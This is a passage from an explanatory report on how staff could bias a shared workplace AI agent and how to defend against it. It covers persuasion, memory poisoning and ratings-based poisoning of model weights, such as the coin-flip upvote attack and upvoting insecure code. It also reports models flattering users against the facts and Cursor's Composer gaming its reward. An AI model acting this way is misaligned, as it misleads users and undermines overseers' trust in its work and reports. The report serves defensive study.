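Persuasion often works immediately or not at all. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) records the turn at which six models gave up a belief in about 19,000 persuasive conversations. Of the beliefs that changed, 62% did so on the first turn and 91% by the second. A third of all the beliefs never changed. GPT-4o-mini kept its belief in 65% of cases, while the small Llama 3.2-3B did so in 9%. All six models are small or old by current standards, and the figures cover only their stated beliefs.

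Conversations between people and a model show a similar slowdown. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked discussions in which either side could change its stance or hold it more or less strongly. These changes became rarer as the conversation continued, and from turn 21 both sides' views were mostly stable. An employee who keeps repeating the same argument may therefore gain little after the first few attempts. In Geng and colleagues' tests, however, actions were still shifting late in the conversation.

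These studies provide little evidence about how much of the change remains the next day. Geng and colleagues measured it immediately after the discussion and left the question of whether it lasts to future work. A persistent agent might save its new opinion as a note, and its next session would then start with the conclusion but without the argument that produced it.

### Agreeing with people the agent remembers

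A stored profile can make a model more agreeable even when the user doesn't argue. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong each time, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

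With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. The memory profile raised this by 45 percentage points. It added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The full history added only 2 to 12 points for Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues suggest that the profile's accompanying instruction to personalise may have mattered more than what the students had said. If so, an organisation could make its agent more sycophantic just by how it tells the agent to use its memory.

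Llama behaved differently, becoming 25 points more sycophantic with the full history. It also became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user, so some of the effect can come simply from having a long history.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *PersistBench*, using test cases they had chosen to be difficult. They gave 18 models memories that included a user's beliefs or self-image, then asked questions whose answers should not depend on either. A model failed a test case if any of its three attempts deferred to the user's view. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched memory off, so memory caused much of the problem but not all of it.

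Memory can also make a model get facts wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with factual questions, after earlier conversations in which the user had mentioned something that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with it, depending on the system. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made results worse across the benchmark's tasks, apparently because the model became more likely to stick with the answer its memory had suggested. A colleague who doubts an agent's answer would do better to give it evidence than simply to question it.

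These three studies measured answers, and the evidence on actions comes mainly from Dabas and colleagues' tests of remembered habits. The eight models they tested changed 5% to 12% of critical settings to a worse value when the memories were neutral, and 38% to 83% when the memories described a user who was, for example, impatient or frugal. The effect persisted when the researchers conveyed the habits through simulated conversation and let Mem0 or another memory system decide what to store. These systems often dropped the personal context, so "I eat quickly because I have other things to do" could be stored as a general preference for speed.

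Adjusting to a user's impatience is close to what personalisation is for, but it causes harm when the agent applies the preference where it isn't appropriate. A shared agent may also apply one person's preference to another person's request. If a manager often tells the agent to keep things quick, and it saves this as a note for the whole channel, it could check a colleague's request less thoroughly than it should. None of these experiments tested a shared agent in this way, so it is unclear whose preferences the agent would follow when they conflict.

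Agreement can be the right response, which complicates measurement. An agent should drop its view when an engineer shows it the correct release date, for example. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the SYCON Bench test measures how quickly and how often a model changes position under sustained pressure, while the SycoDrift test also rates each of the user's claims for validity, stakes and openness. SycoDrift is better suited to a workplace, where many of the people pressing an agent to change its mind will be right.

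### What can slow or reverse the build-up

Letting agents correct their own memories can reduce unsafe answers. Xie and colleagues gave their models a tool for rewriting misleading memories and, for health and finance questions, a web search for checking them. Under biased feedback, the tool reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the third round from 80% to 30%. It was less effective on tasks that involved other tools, reducing the same model's rate only from 86% to 75%.

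A correction works less well if the old record stays in memory. Xiang and colleagues tested this by having simulated users change a preference partway through their history. With the small model Qwen3-8B, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference 99% of the time, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those cases. When Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, the same model answered correctly 53% of the time, compared with 26% when it retrieved both. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 73% with A-Mem. A colleague who spots a slanted note should therefore have it deleted or rewritten, because the model may still follow the old note if a second one merely contradicts it.

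Accurate records from colleagues weaken a campaign. If colleagues add another 20 sound records about the supplier while the employee adds five slanted ones, the chance of retrieving at least one slanted record falls from 50% to 30%, and the chance that most of the retrieved records are slanted falls from 9% to 3%. This fits the experiments in which legitimate records crowded out false ones. But colleagues need a reason to mention the supplier, and those whose deliveries arrive on time may never do so.

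Dropping stale entries removes old slanted remarks if the employee who made them has lost interest or left the company. But if the employee is still adding them, a system that favours recent records will discard the older, sound records first and gradually increase the slanted share.

None of these studies followed a workplace agent for months. The longest period of real use was two weeks, in Jain and colleagues' study, where the participants were students who each had a private chatbot. The other studies simulated a history or compressed it into a few rounds. Anthropic's office shop has run for much longer, but the published accounts cover its incidents and finances, not how it responded to the same set of requests at regular intervals. Without such measurements, which drift monitoring also relies on, nobody can tell how fast a shared agent changes in an ordinary office, or whether its users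 correct it as quickly as they bias it.

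## How staff feedback can change the model itself

Training on staff ratings changes the model's weights, which a saved note or a long conversation does not do. The change affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who share no channel or agent memory with the employee who gave the ratings.

### From a rating to new weights

When an employee clicks thumbs-up, the software can store the prompt, the response and the rating as one record. A developer gathers many of these records and runs a training program that adjusts the model's weights in small steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one training method, reinforcement learning. The model writes new responses during training, several reward signals score them, and the program makes high-scoring responses more likely. User ratings can supply one of the signals.

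Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler because it trains on the preferences themselves, without new responses to score. It needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, as:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β × ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ) ]

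r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

- θ stands for the model's weights, and L(θ) is the loss with those weights.
- x is the prompt, y_w the response the rater preferred and y_l the one they rejected.
- E means the average over all the pairs in the training data.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training.
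- log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Larger values keep the trained model closer to the reference.

r(x, y) is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Suppose a rater preferred a short payment report to one that mentions a missing approval. Before training, the two models are identical, so both values of r are zero and the loss for this pair is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the short report and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1. The formula does not represent who gave the rating, whether they had authority over approvals, or whether the short report left out something important.

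Most rating buttons apply to one response at a time, so they don't produce pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works with these single ratings. It measures how much more likely the model being trained is to give a response than the reference model is, and compares that with a baseline for how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes this relative likelihood above the baseline for responses with a thumbs-up and below it for those with a thumbs-down.

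*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research framework that trains an agent on users' next replies, without needing a feedback button. A second model assesses whether each reply expresses satisfaction, so asking the same question again counts against the agent's first answer. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns it into a hint. The framework then trains the agent to respond without the hint as it would have with it. In simulations of users from different professions, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

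*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions after checking that each one is a clear verdict. An employee whose agent learned this way could change its weights just by correcting it. However, the check may misread polite or sarcastic feedback. The teacher model that labelled the training examples had written 6,506 reactions itself, yet it read about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks among them as approval. An employee who writes "thanks, I'll sort out the rest myself" might therefore reward the agent for work they are about to redo.

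### One user with a thumbs-up button

Hillel and colleagues tested how far a single user could change a model with only prompts and ratings. This attacker can't access the training data or write the responses, so they have to get the model to produce a false statement before they can upvote it.

The basic method is to ask the model to flip a coin. In one example, the prompt asks for a sentence describing a "wag" as an African jungle animal if the coin lands heads, and a sentence describing Wag as a dog-walking app if it lands tails. The prompt ends with the ordinary question "What is Wag?" The attacker upvotes the answer about the animal, which is invented, and downvotes the answer about the app.

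The coin makes the model give the false answer only some of the time. If it never did, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little left to change. Ending with an ordinary question ties the rating to that question, so the preference can carry over to people who ask it without mentioning a coin.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. For the invented animals, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) came from the attacker, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Training with KTO took less than an hour on one chip.

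For comparison, the researchers first put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. With the same 10% share, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit for the coin method. With prompts and ratings alone, the model still learned the invented facts, but the effect was weaker in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, and weaker with DPO than with KTO.

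The same method worked on subjects of more practical importance, including financial news and code security. The researchers planted false news stories, including one that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points at an emergency meeting. In the code experiment, the attacker asked for a program that contacts a web service and upvoted versions that switch off the check on the server's identity, which lets someone who intercepts the connection pose as the service. A few hundred ratings were enough to make the model write the insecure version more often.

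#### Why the general test scores stayed the same

After each kind of training, the researchers ran TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering school and university subjects. The score barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, when they put the false answers about invented animals directly into the data. It also stayed roughly level in the code experiment as the number of poisoned examples grew.

An exam of this kind measures broad ability, which the attack does not change. None of the questions concerns wags, and a model can answer history or physics questions correctly and still write insecure code. A tester would notice the change only if the exam included a question on the same subject and the tester knew how the earlier version had answered it. A general benchmark would therefore probably miss a shared workplace agent's learned preference for one supplier, however strong that preference was.

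#### How much of this an employee could do

The researchers used no real product and simulated the ratings by labelling the examples themselves. Both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers also tried the coin prompt on the much stronger GPT-5, which produced a balanced mix of the two answers, but they did not train it on the results. They note that commercial providers may already filter out this kind of feedback.

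Ten percent of the ratings is also a lot for one person to give. If 50 employees gave 2,000 ratings in total and one of them gave 200, the other 49 would average about 37 each. The insider would be rating more than five times as often as a typical colleague, which would be easy to notice by counting each person's ratings.

An employee could do this without the coin, by asking the agent for several drafts of a payment report and upvoting the ones that leave out the second approval. This would look like normal use. A group of honest colleagues with the same preference could have the same effect, and could easily reach a 10% share. Their shared bias would not cancel out across many raters the way random mistakes tend to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for raters who work under the same distressing conditions, though its numbers are illustrative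 and have not yet been tested on real data.

### How few examples are enough

The 10% share is reassuring only if an attacker always needs a fixed share of the data, in which case a large enough product would dilute any one person's contribution. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and inserted documents meant to make each model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

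The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed to attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

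Only part of this applies to staff feedback. Souly and colleagues' attacker writes the whole example, including the response, whereas an employee can only approve or reject what the model produces. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also trained the model to copy complete answers rather than to learn from ratings. *DPOison-VL* (2026) is closer in method because it attacks DPO directly. It reports high success rates on two models that handle images and text when 2% of the preference pairs are poisoned, but its attacker also creates the pairs.

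The trigger is probably the most important difference. Clean examples don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it. An employee who wants the agent to skip approvals in general competes with every colleague who upvotes a report that mentions approvals, so the employee's share of the ratings on that subject should matter. But if the employee upvotes reports that omit approvals only when they concern one obscure supplier, the supplier's name may work much like a trigger, because nobody else is rating reports about that supplier. No experiment described here tests that case.

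### Which products learn from their users

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay is poor evidence about learning from feedback, because users had told it to repeat some of these messages. Its technology also has little in common with a modern agent's.

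Composer, Cursor's model for writing software, is the clearest current case of frequent training on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from people using the current version, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it sees no significant decline. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

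One person's reactions make up a tiny part of billions of tokens, so an individual programmer would struggle to steer Composer on a common subject. The problems Cursor describes came from the model rather than from individual users. At first, the training program discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward.

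These examples show that a training program can reward something different from what its designers wanted. An employee who understood the reward could exploit the difference. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would learn from far fewer people, so each employee's reactions would have more influence on it.

#### What vendors do with business conversations

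The main vendors do not train on business customers' conversations by default. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* makes this commitment for products including ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. OpenAI also states that a customer's custom models are for that customer alone.

Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products but makes an exception for feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The stored copy leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone pasted it into the chat. An Owner can turn the rating button off for the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also let a customer share much more by opting in to a Development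 Partner Program, which permits training on the data the customer submits.

If the purchaser tells an agent that a supplier's invoices need no second approval, neither company will train on the remark by default. But if the purchaser gives Claude's reply a thumbs-up, Anthropic may train on the conversation, even though nobody in charge of the purchaser's company decided this. The effect of one conversation on a model that serves all of Anthropic's customers would almost certainly be too small to notice.

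The risk is greater for a company that tunes its own model on its staff's ratings, because a few dozen people may supply all the feedback. It is unclear how many companies do this. With standard business products, an employee is much more likely to change an agent through its memory than through its weights.

### How a change in the weights differs from a note

An administrator with access to the memory can read a one-sentence note about the supplier. If the purchaser teaches the same preference through ratings, training spreads it across many of the model's parameters, where the administrator can't read it. They can only give the model requests and look for a pattern in its answers.

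It is also harder to find out who caused the change. A note can include a link to the original message, but a new set of weights combines the effects of every rating in the training data. If the developer has kept the ratings with names attached, it can list who rated answers about the supplier. To measure one person's influence, it could train a second version without that person's ratings and compare the two. That is practical for a small model that trains in an hour, like Zephyr in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, but not for a large commercial one. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's identity before using the feedback, which protects employees' privacy but makes such investigations harder.

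A note affects only the sessions that load it, and in the memory experiments many false notes had no effect because the system failed to retrieve them. The model uses its weights in every session, so a learned preference doesn't depend on retrieval and isn't limited to one channel. It can still apply only to a narrow subject, as the planted belief about wags did.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model after an update made it excessively agreeable. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal contributed to the problem, along with other changes. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It quickly reduced the harm by changing the model's standing instructions, then on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24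 hours.

OpenAI caught its problem within days because the change was obvious to millions of people. A preference for one supplier might go unnoticed for weeks. If a product released a new version every five hours, each built on the last, it would go through 67 versions in two weeks. Restoring the last version without the preference would discard anything useful the model had learned since, and the preference could return if the developer trained on the same ratings again. Restoring the weights also would not remove any notes that the altered model had written to memory.

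Further training on clean data is a gentler remedy, but an unreliable one. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger phrase, then continued training it on clean text. The switching weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not explain why.

Some systems learn from feedback by rewriting a text file of skills or lessons that the model reads before each task, without changing the model's weights. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies how malicious feedback can plant a hidden rule in such a file. The rule can affect every task that uses the altered skill, much as a change in the weights would, but an administrator can open the file, find the rule and delete it.

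### Defences for feedback training

#### Capping each rater's influence

A developer can limit how many of one person's ratings enter each round of training. If the cap is 1% and a round has 2,000 ratings, each person can contribute at most 20, so an attacker who needed 200 would have to recruit nine colleagues or control nine more accounts.

Even with a cap on the number of ratings, a person can exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single rater who misreports their preferences can make the result of some existing training methods almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The paper proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately, then taking the median for each feature of a response. Suppose five people's ratings imply that brevity is worth 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40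 points. The average is 10.4, mostly because of the 40. The median is 3, and would still be 3 if the 40 were 400.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method that never gives anyone a reason to misreport achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. Their median method avoids this limit by making extra assumptions and accepting a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each person supplies more ratings. One assumption is, roughly, that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. That may not hold if shorter reports also tend to leave out approvals. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested it on a deployed model.

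The problem may be smaller if raters have less room to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary training approaches a rule under which no rater gains by answering dishonestly, if raters can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly. Counting one verdict per person on each question would bring a workplace system closer to that condition.

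All these methods require knowing which ratings came from the same person, so a developer has to apply them before removing identities from the data. They also do little about colleagues who share a bias, since five buyers who like the same supplier can each stay under the cap and together move the median.

#### Delaying updates

A developer can hold new ratings for a few weeks before training on them, which leaves time to look for unusual patterns and for colleagues to rate answers on the same subjects. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording each rater's level of authority and how fast they submit ratings, and watching for sudden shifts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. These checks work best against an attacker who submits many slanted ratings quickly. An employee who adds four a week would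 produce no spike, and a delay of a few weeks would only postpone the effect.

Delay also makes training less effective. Cursor updates Composer quickly partly so that the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one whose responses people reacted to. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make an already noisy process harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company that tunes its model once a quarter with DPO or KTO loses less by waiting. The case for delay rests on this kind of reasoning because none of the studies here measured how many attacks it would stop.

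#### Comparing versions before release

Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. One measure in the user trials was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that the update had used as a reward. Trials that measure whether users like the answers are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to please users too much.

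OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the measurements look good. The most useful test for an insider's influence is for the developer to give the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests from the organisation's own work and compare their responses. If the old version asks for a second approval before paying a supplier and the new one doesn't, someone can find out why before the change reaches staff.

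The developer can also use the ratings to decide what to test, by finding subjects where a few people supplied most of the ratings and writing plain questions about them. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 200 of the 2,000 examples concerned invented animals, so a reviewer who sorted the examples by subject would have found them quickly. Asking the new model "What is Wag?" would then have exposed the change that TinyMMLU did not detect.

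## Protecting an agent's memory

On Monday an employee sends a company's payments agent a new account number with the message "Our packaging supplier has changed banks. Please use this account from now on." The company is due to pay the supplier £18,000 on Friday. The message could be true, the employee could be passing on a fraudster's email in good faith, or the employee could own the new account, and the wording might be identical in all three cases.

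Between the message and the transfer, the company has several chances to stop a wrong payment. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists memory and context poisoning as risk ASI06 and recommends measures at most of these points. It advises developers to scan each entry before the agent saves it, separate the memories of different users and subjects, record where entries came from, and let unverified ones expire. It also advises them to prevent an agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory, require human review of high-risk actions, and keep snapshots to undo bad changes. Experiments suggest that several of these measures are weak against a plain false statement, and few experiments have tested them against a colleague.

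### Two older models of integrity

Kenneth Biba's approach to protecting important records, mentioned earlier, comes from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a 1977 report for the research organisation MITRE. The report gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, which represents how far the organisation can rely on it. Under Biba's strict policy, a program may not read data from a lower level or write to data at a higher one. Unreliable information therefore cannot reach important records, even through a program that has read it. Under a looser policy, a program may read lower-level data, but its level then falls to match and it can no longer write to anything higher.

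Neither policy suits a payments agent well. The strict one would bar an agent that issues payments from reading staff messages. The looser one would let it read them, but it could not pay anyone after reading a single message. One message can also mix material that deserves different levels of trust. The employee may know better than anyone whether the last delivery arrived but have no authority over bank details, and the agent might put both in the same note.

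David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) starts from the needs of businesses, which mainly want to prevent fraud and error. In their model, people can change protected data only through approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Each procedure must leave the data in a valid state, just as double-entry bookkeeping matches every debit with a credit. Information from outside starts as unprotected, and a procedure must either convert it into a valid form or reject it. The model also requires separation of duties and a log that procedures can add to but not alter.

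This model is harder to apply when a procedure accepts free text. A company can approve a form that takes an account number, because the number has a fixed format and the bank can confirm who holds the account, but it cannot specify in advance what a valid sentence about a supplier looks like. The language model that condenses the sentence may keep a caveat one time and drop it another, so nobody can certify that it always produces a valid record. The resulting note also sits outside the protected data, so a company could guard its official supplier register perfectly and still pay the wrong account if the agent took the number from its notes.

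### Before the agent saves a note

An agent that saves less is harder to mislead. Dash and colleagues found that plausible false facts entered memory in 8% of attempts on OpenClaw and 65% of attempts on Hermes, which saves more freely. They recommend precise rules on what an agent may store. The payments agent's rules could forbid notes that contain account numbers or approval limits. The agent would lose little, since those details belong in the supplier register. Software can recognise an account number, but it would probably miss a note such as "use the details in my email of 3 March", which could lead the agent to the same account.

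The company could also let only the accounts team add notes about suppliers. That would stop the employee if they worked on another team, but not a mistaken or dishonest member of the accounts team. The agent would also learn nothing from warehouse staff, who know which suppliers deliver late.

#### Filtering by content

Some filters try to separate instructions from facts, so that a document can inform the agent without telling it what to do. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 68% of memory attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, while the worst caught 23% and raised false alarms on 53%. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped two of them modestly and made the best one slightly worse. The new account number would reach the agent as a statement of fact, the kind of content these detectors are worst at catching.

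A filter that catches most hidden instructions can still let false statements through. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage filter in Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. At its best, the filter caught 83% of instructions hidden in outside content. Karunanidhi then wrote 360 false statements into a memory of personal conversations, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. One gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The filter rejected none of them, and the agent's accuracy on questions about those subjects fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of this kind would not help, because it would need the true answer to recognize a false one.

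Filters that look for strange wording have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues tested MemPoison against a filter that discards entries to which a language model assigns a low probability. At the filter's strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and the agent answered 71% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. When another defence reworded entries and queries, the attack succeeded in 77% to 89% of tests. Both defences target MemPoison's artificial trigger phrase. A false statement about a new bank account needs no such phrase, and rewording it would not remove the false information.

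#### Scoring each entry's trustworthiness

Sunil and colleagues combined several checks into one trust score between 0 and 1. Their system looked for suspicious phrases and dangerous code, used a language model to assess whether the agent's work was relevant, and compared the agent's answer with the dataset's correct answer, which a workplace would seldom have. The system saved only high-scoring entries. It also lowered their scores as they aged and ignored entries whose scores fell below a threshold.

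With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 of 151 and saved the other 82, 54 of which were attacks. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so the later check on stored entries would have removed none of them.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that such systems need carefully calibrated thresholds, but every entry rejected in the Gemini run scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have given the same result. The problem was the score, which reflected how convincing the model found an entry. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confident tone can earn a false entry high trust. Its remedy is to give each entry the lower of two scores, one for content and one for source, so that good wording can't make up for a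 poor source.

#### Asking a person

A human reviewer can check facts outside the conversation, for example by phoning the supplier. Reading the proposed note alone is unlikely to be enough, since human inspectors struggled to spot MemIncept's harmless-looking records. Review therefore works best when the software sends each note to someone responsible for the subject, such as the accounts team for bank details. Reviewing notes takes time, and a reviewer who receives dozens of trivial ones a day may start approving them without looking. None of the experiments described here measured how well people do this kind of review.

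### While the note is in storage

#### Labels that record the source

A provenance label could record that the bank-details note came from a named employee in purchasing, by chat, on Monday morning. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that stores four such fields with each entry: who created it, by what route, how trusted the creator was at the time, and every later change. An investigator can use these fields to find every entry that came from one source.

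An agent can easily lose labels when it rewrites its notes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which merging notes preserved a claim but erased the limits on who could act on it. It also cites work in which memory software recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack.

An attacker can exploit this loss. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes three methods: the agent summarises untrusted text, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several copies that look like independent confirmation. Louck checked every possible state of a small formal model and found that no defence in it was secure if it relied only on an entry's content or on a source record that rewriting could erase. This result supports attaching a permanent label when the agent first saves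 an entry, and trusting anything derived from that entry no more than the entry itself.

*MemLineage* (2026) protects labels with cryptographic signatures and records which entries each new one came from. In one test, an agent summarised a vendor's document and later read only the summary, which the system still treated as untrusted. This caution becomes more restrictive as the agent combines sources. If the agent summarises a week of team discussion together with one outside email, the system must give the whole summary the email's low level of trust.

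These schemes mostly guard against outsiders, so an insider's statement may be labeled as trusted from the start. Aegis gives users' messages a trust level of internal or higher, and Louck's system lets information from the user justify a payment. Unless the software can also check who has authority over what, it will treat the employee's message about bank details the same as one from the head of accounts.

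#### Separate memories

A separate memory for each person, like Microsoft 365 Copilot's, would limit the effect of Monday's message to the employee's own payment requests. A separate memory for each team would protect the accounts team from a purchaser's mistake, but not from its own. Separation also keeps useful warnings from spreading. If someone in accounts warned the agent that a fraudster was reading the supplier's email, the agent would not recall the warning when a purchaser mentioned new bank details.

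#### Expiry dates

A company can set unverified notes to expire after a fixed time. This limits how long an old mistake can do harm, but a fraudster who wants Friday's payment needs a planted note to last only four days.

Forgetting can also remove useful material faster than harmful material. With a forgetting process running, the MemPoison attack's success rate fell by 5 percentage points between rounds 10 and 40 of the harmless conversation that followed the attack, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 8. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the system more likely to keep a false entry by presenting it as important.

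A rule that trusts older notes less could make matters worse in the payments example. The supplier's correct account might have been in memory for two years, so the agent would trust Monday's note more. Verified entries should therefore remain trusted until someone with authority replaces them.

### When the agent recalls the note

#### Favouring trusted sources

A memory system can rank notes by how much it trusts their source as well as by how closely they match the request. Aegis adds the two together, along with some other terms:

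score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

An untrusted note has a trust value of 0, and an internal note has a trust value of 0.7. If the other terms are equal, the untrusted note ranks higher only when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s. The product originally set w_t to 0.15 and w_s to 0.60, so an advantage of more than 0.175 was enough. Karunanidhi's false statements echoed the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32.

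Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the required advantage to 0.544. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 120 questions.

| What was in memory | Without trust weighting | w_t = 0.15 | w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements marked untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with many harmless notes also marked untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
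| No false statements, but the notes with the answers marked untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The original setting had almost no effect. The stronger one helped against false statements, but it also excluded true notes from untrusted sources, even when only those notes contained the answer. The 70% figure overstates the protection because the weighting also removed irrelevant notes that might have distracted the agent. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources, rather than lowering each note's score, but has not built or tested this. In the payments example, all of these settings would favour the employee's message because Aegis would mark it as internal.

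*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a better result for small models that store a limited number of memories. Taking provenance into account cut the success rate of planted instructions from about 80% to zero, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. Attackers who could forge an entry's origin still succeeded some of the time. Accuracy was highest with a moderate penalty for harmful entries and fell when the penalty was strong enough to remove useful ones. The system lowered the trust it assigned to the planted entries partly because they gave orders, so a false statement of fact might succeed more often.

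#### Scoring people by their record

Bhardwaj's system scores each contributor instead of each note. In simulations with 200 operations per contributor, honest contributors ended with an average trust score of 0.945 and a constantly malicious one with 0.048. A contributor that behaved well for 100 operations before it started inserting false content fell to 0.249. The system blocks further writing below 0.3.

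A single false statement about a bank account would barely affect the score of an employee with a long, honest record. The system also lowers a contributor's score for contradicting existing memories, even when the contributor is correcting a mistake. The simulated contributors were AI agents and the data were artificial, so the clear separation between good and bad scores is weak evidence of how the system would score office staff.

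#### The cost of filtering at recall

Most of an agent's work involves no attack, so a defence's effect on ordinary use matters a great deal. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four simple defences on harmless conversations. One defence, which had a language model judge each message before the agent saved anything from it, blocked 9 of 2,250 messages and increased token use by 1.5%.

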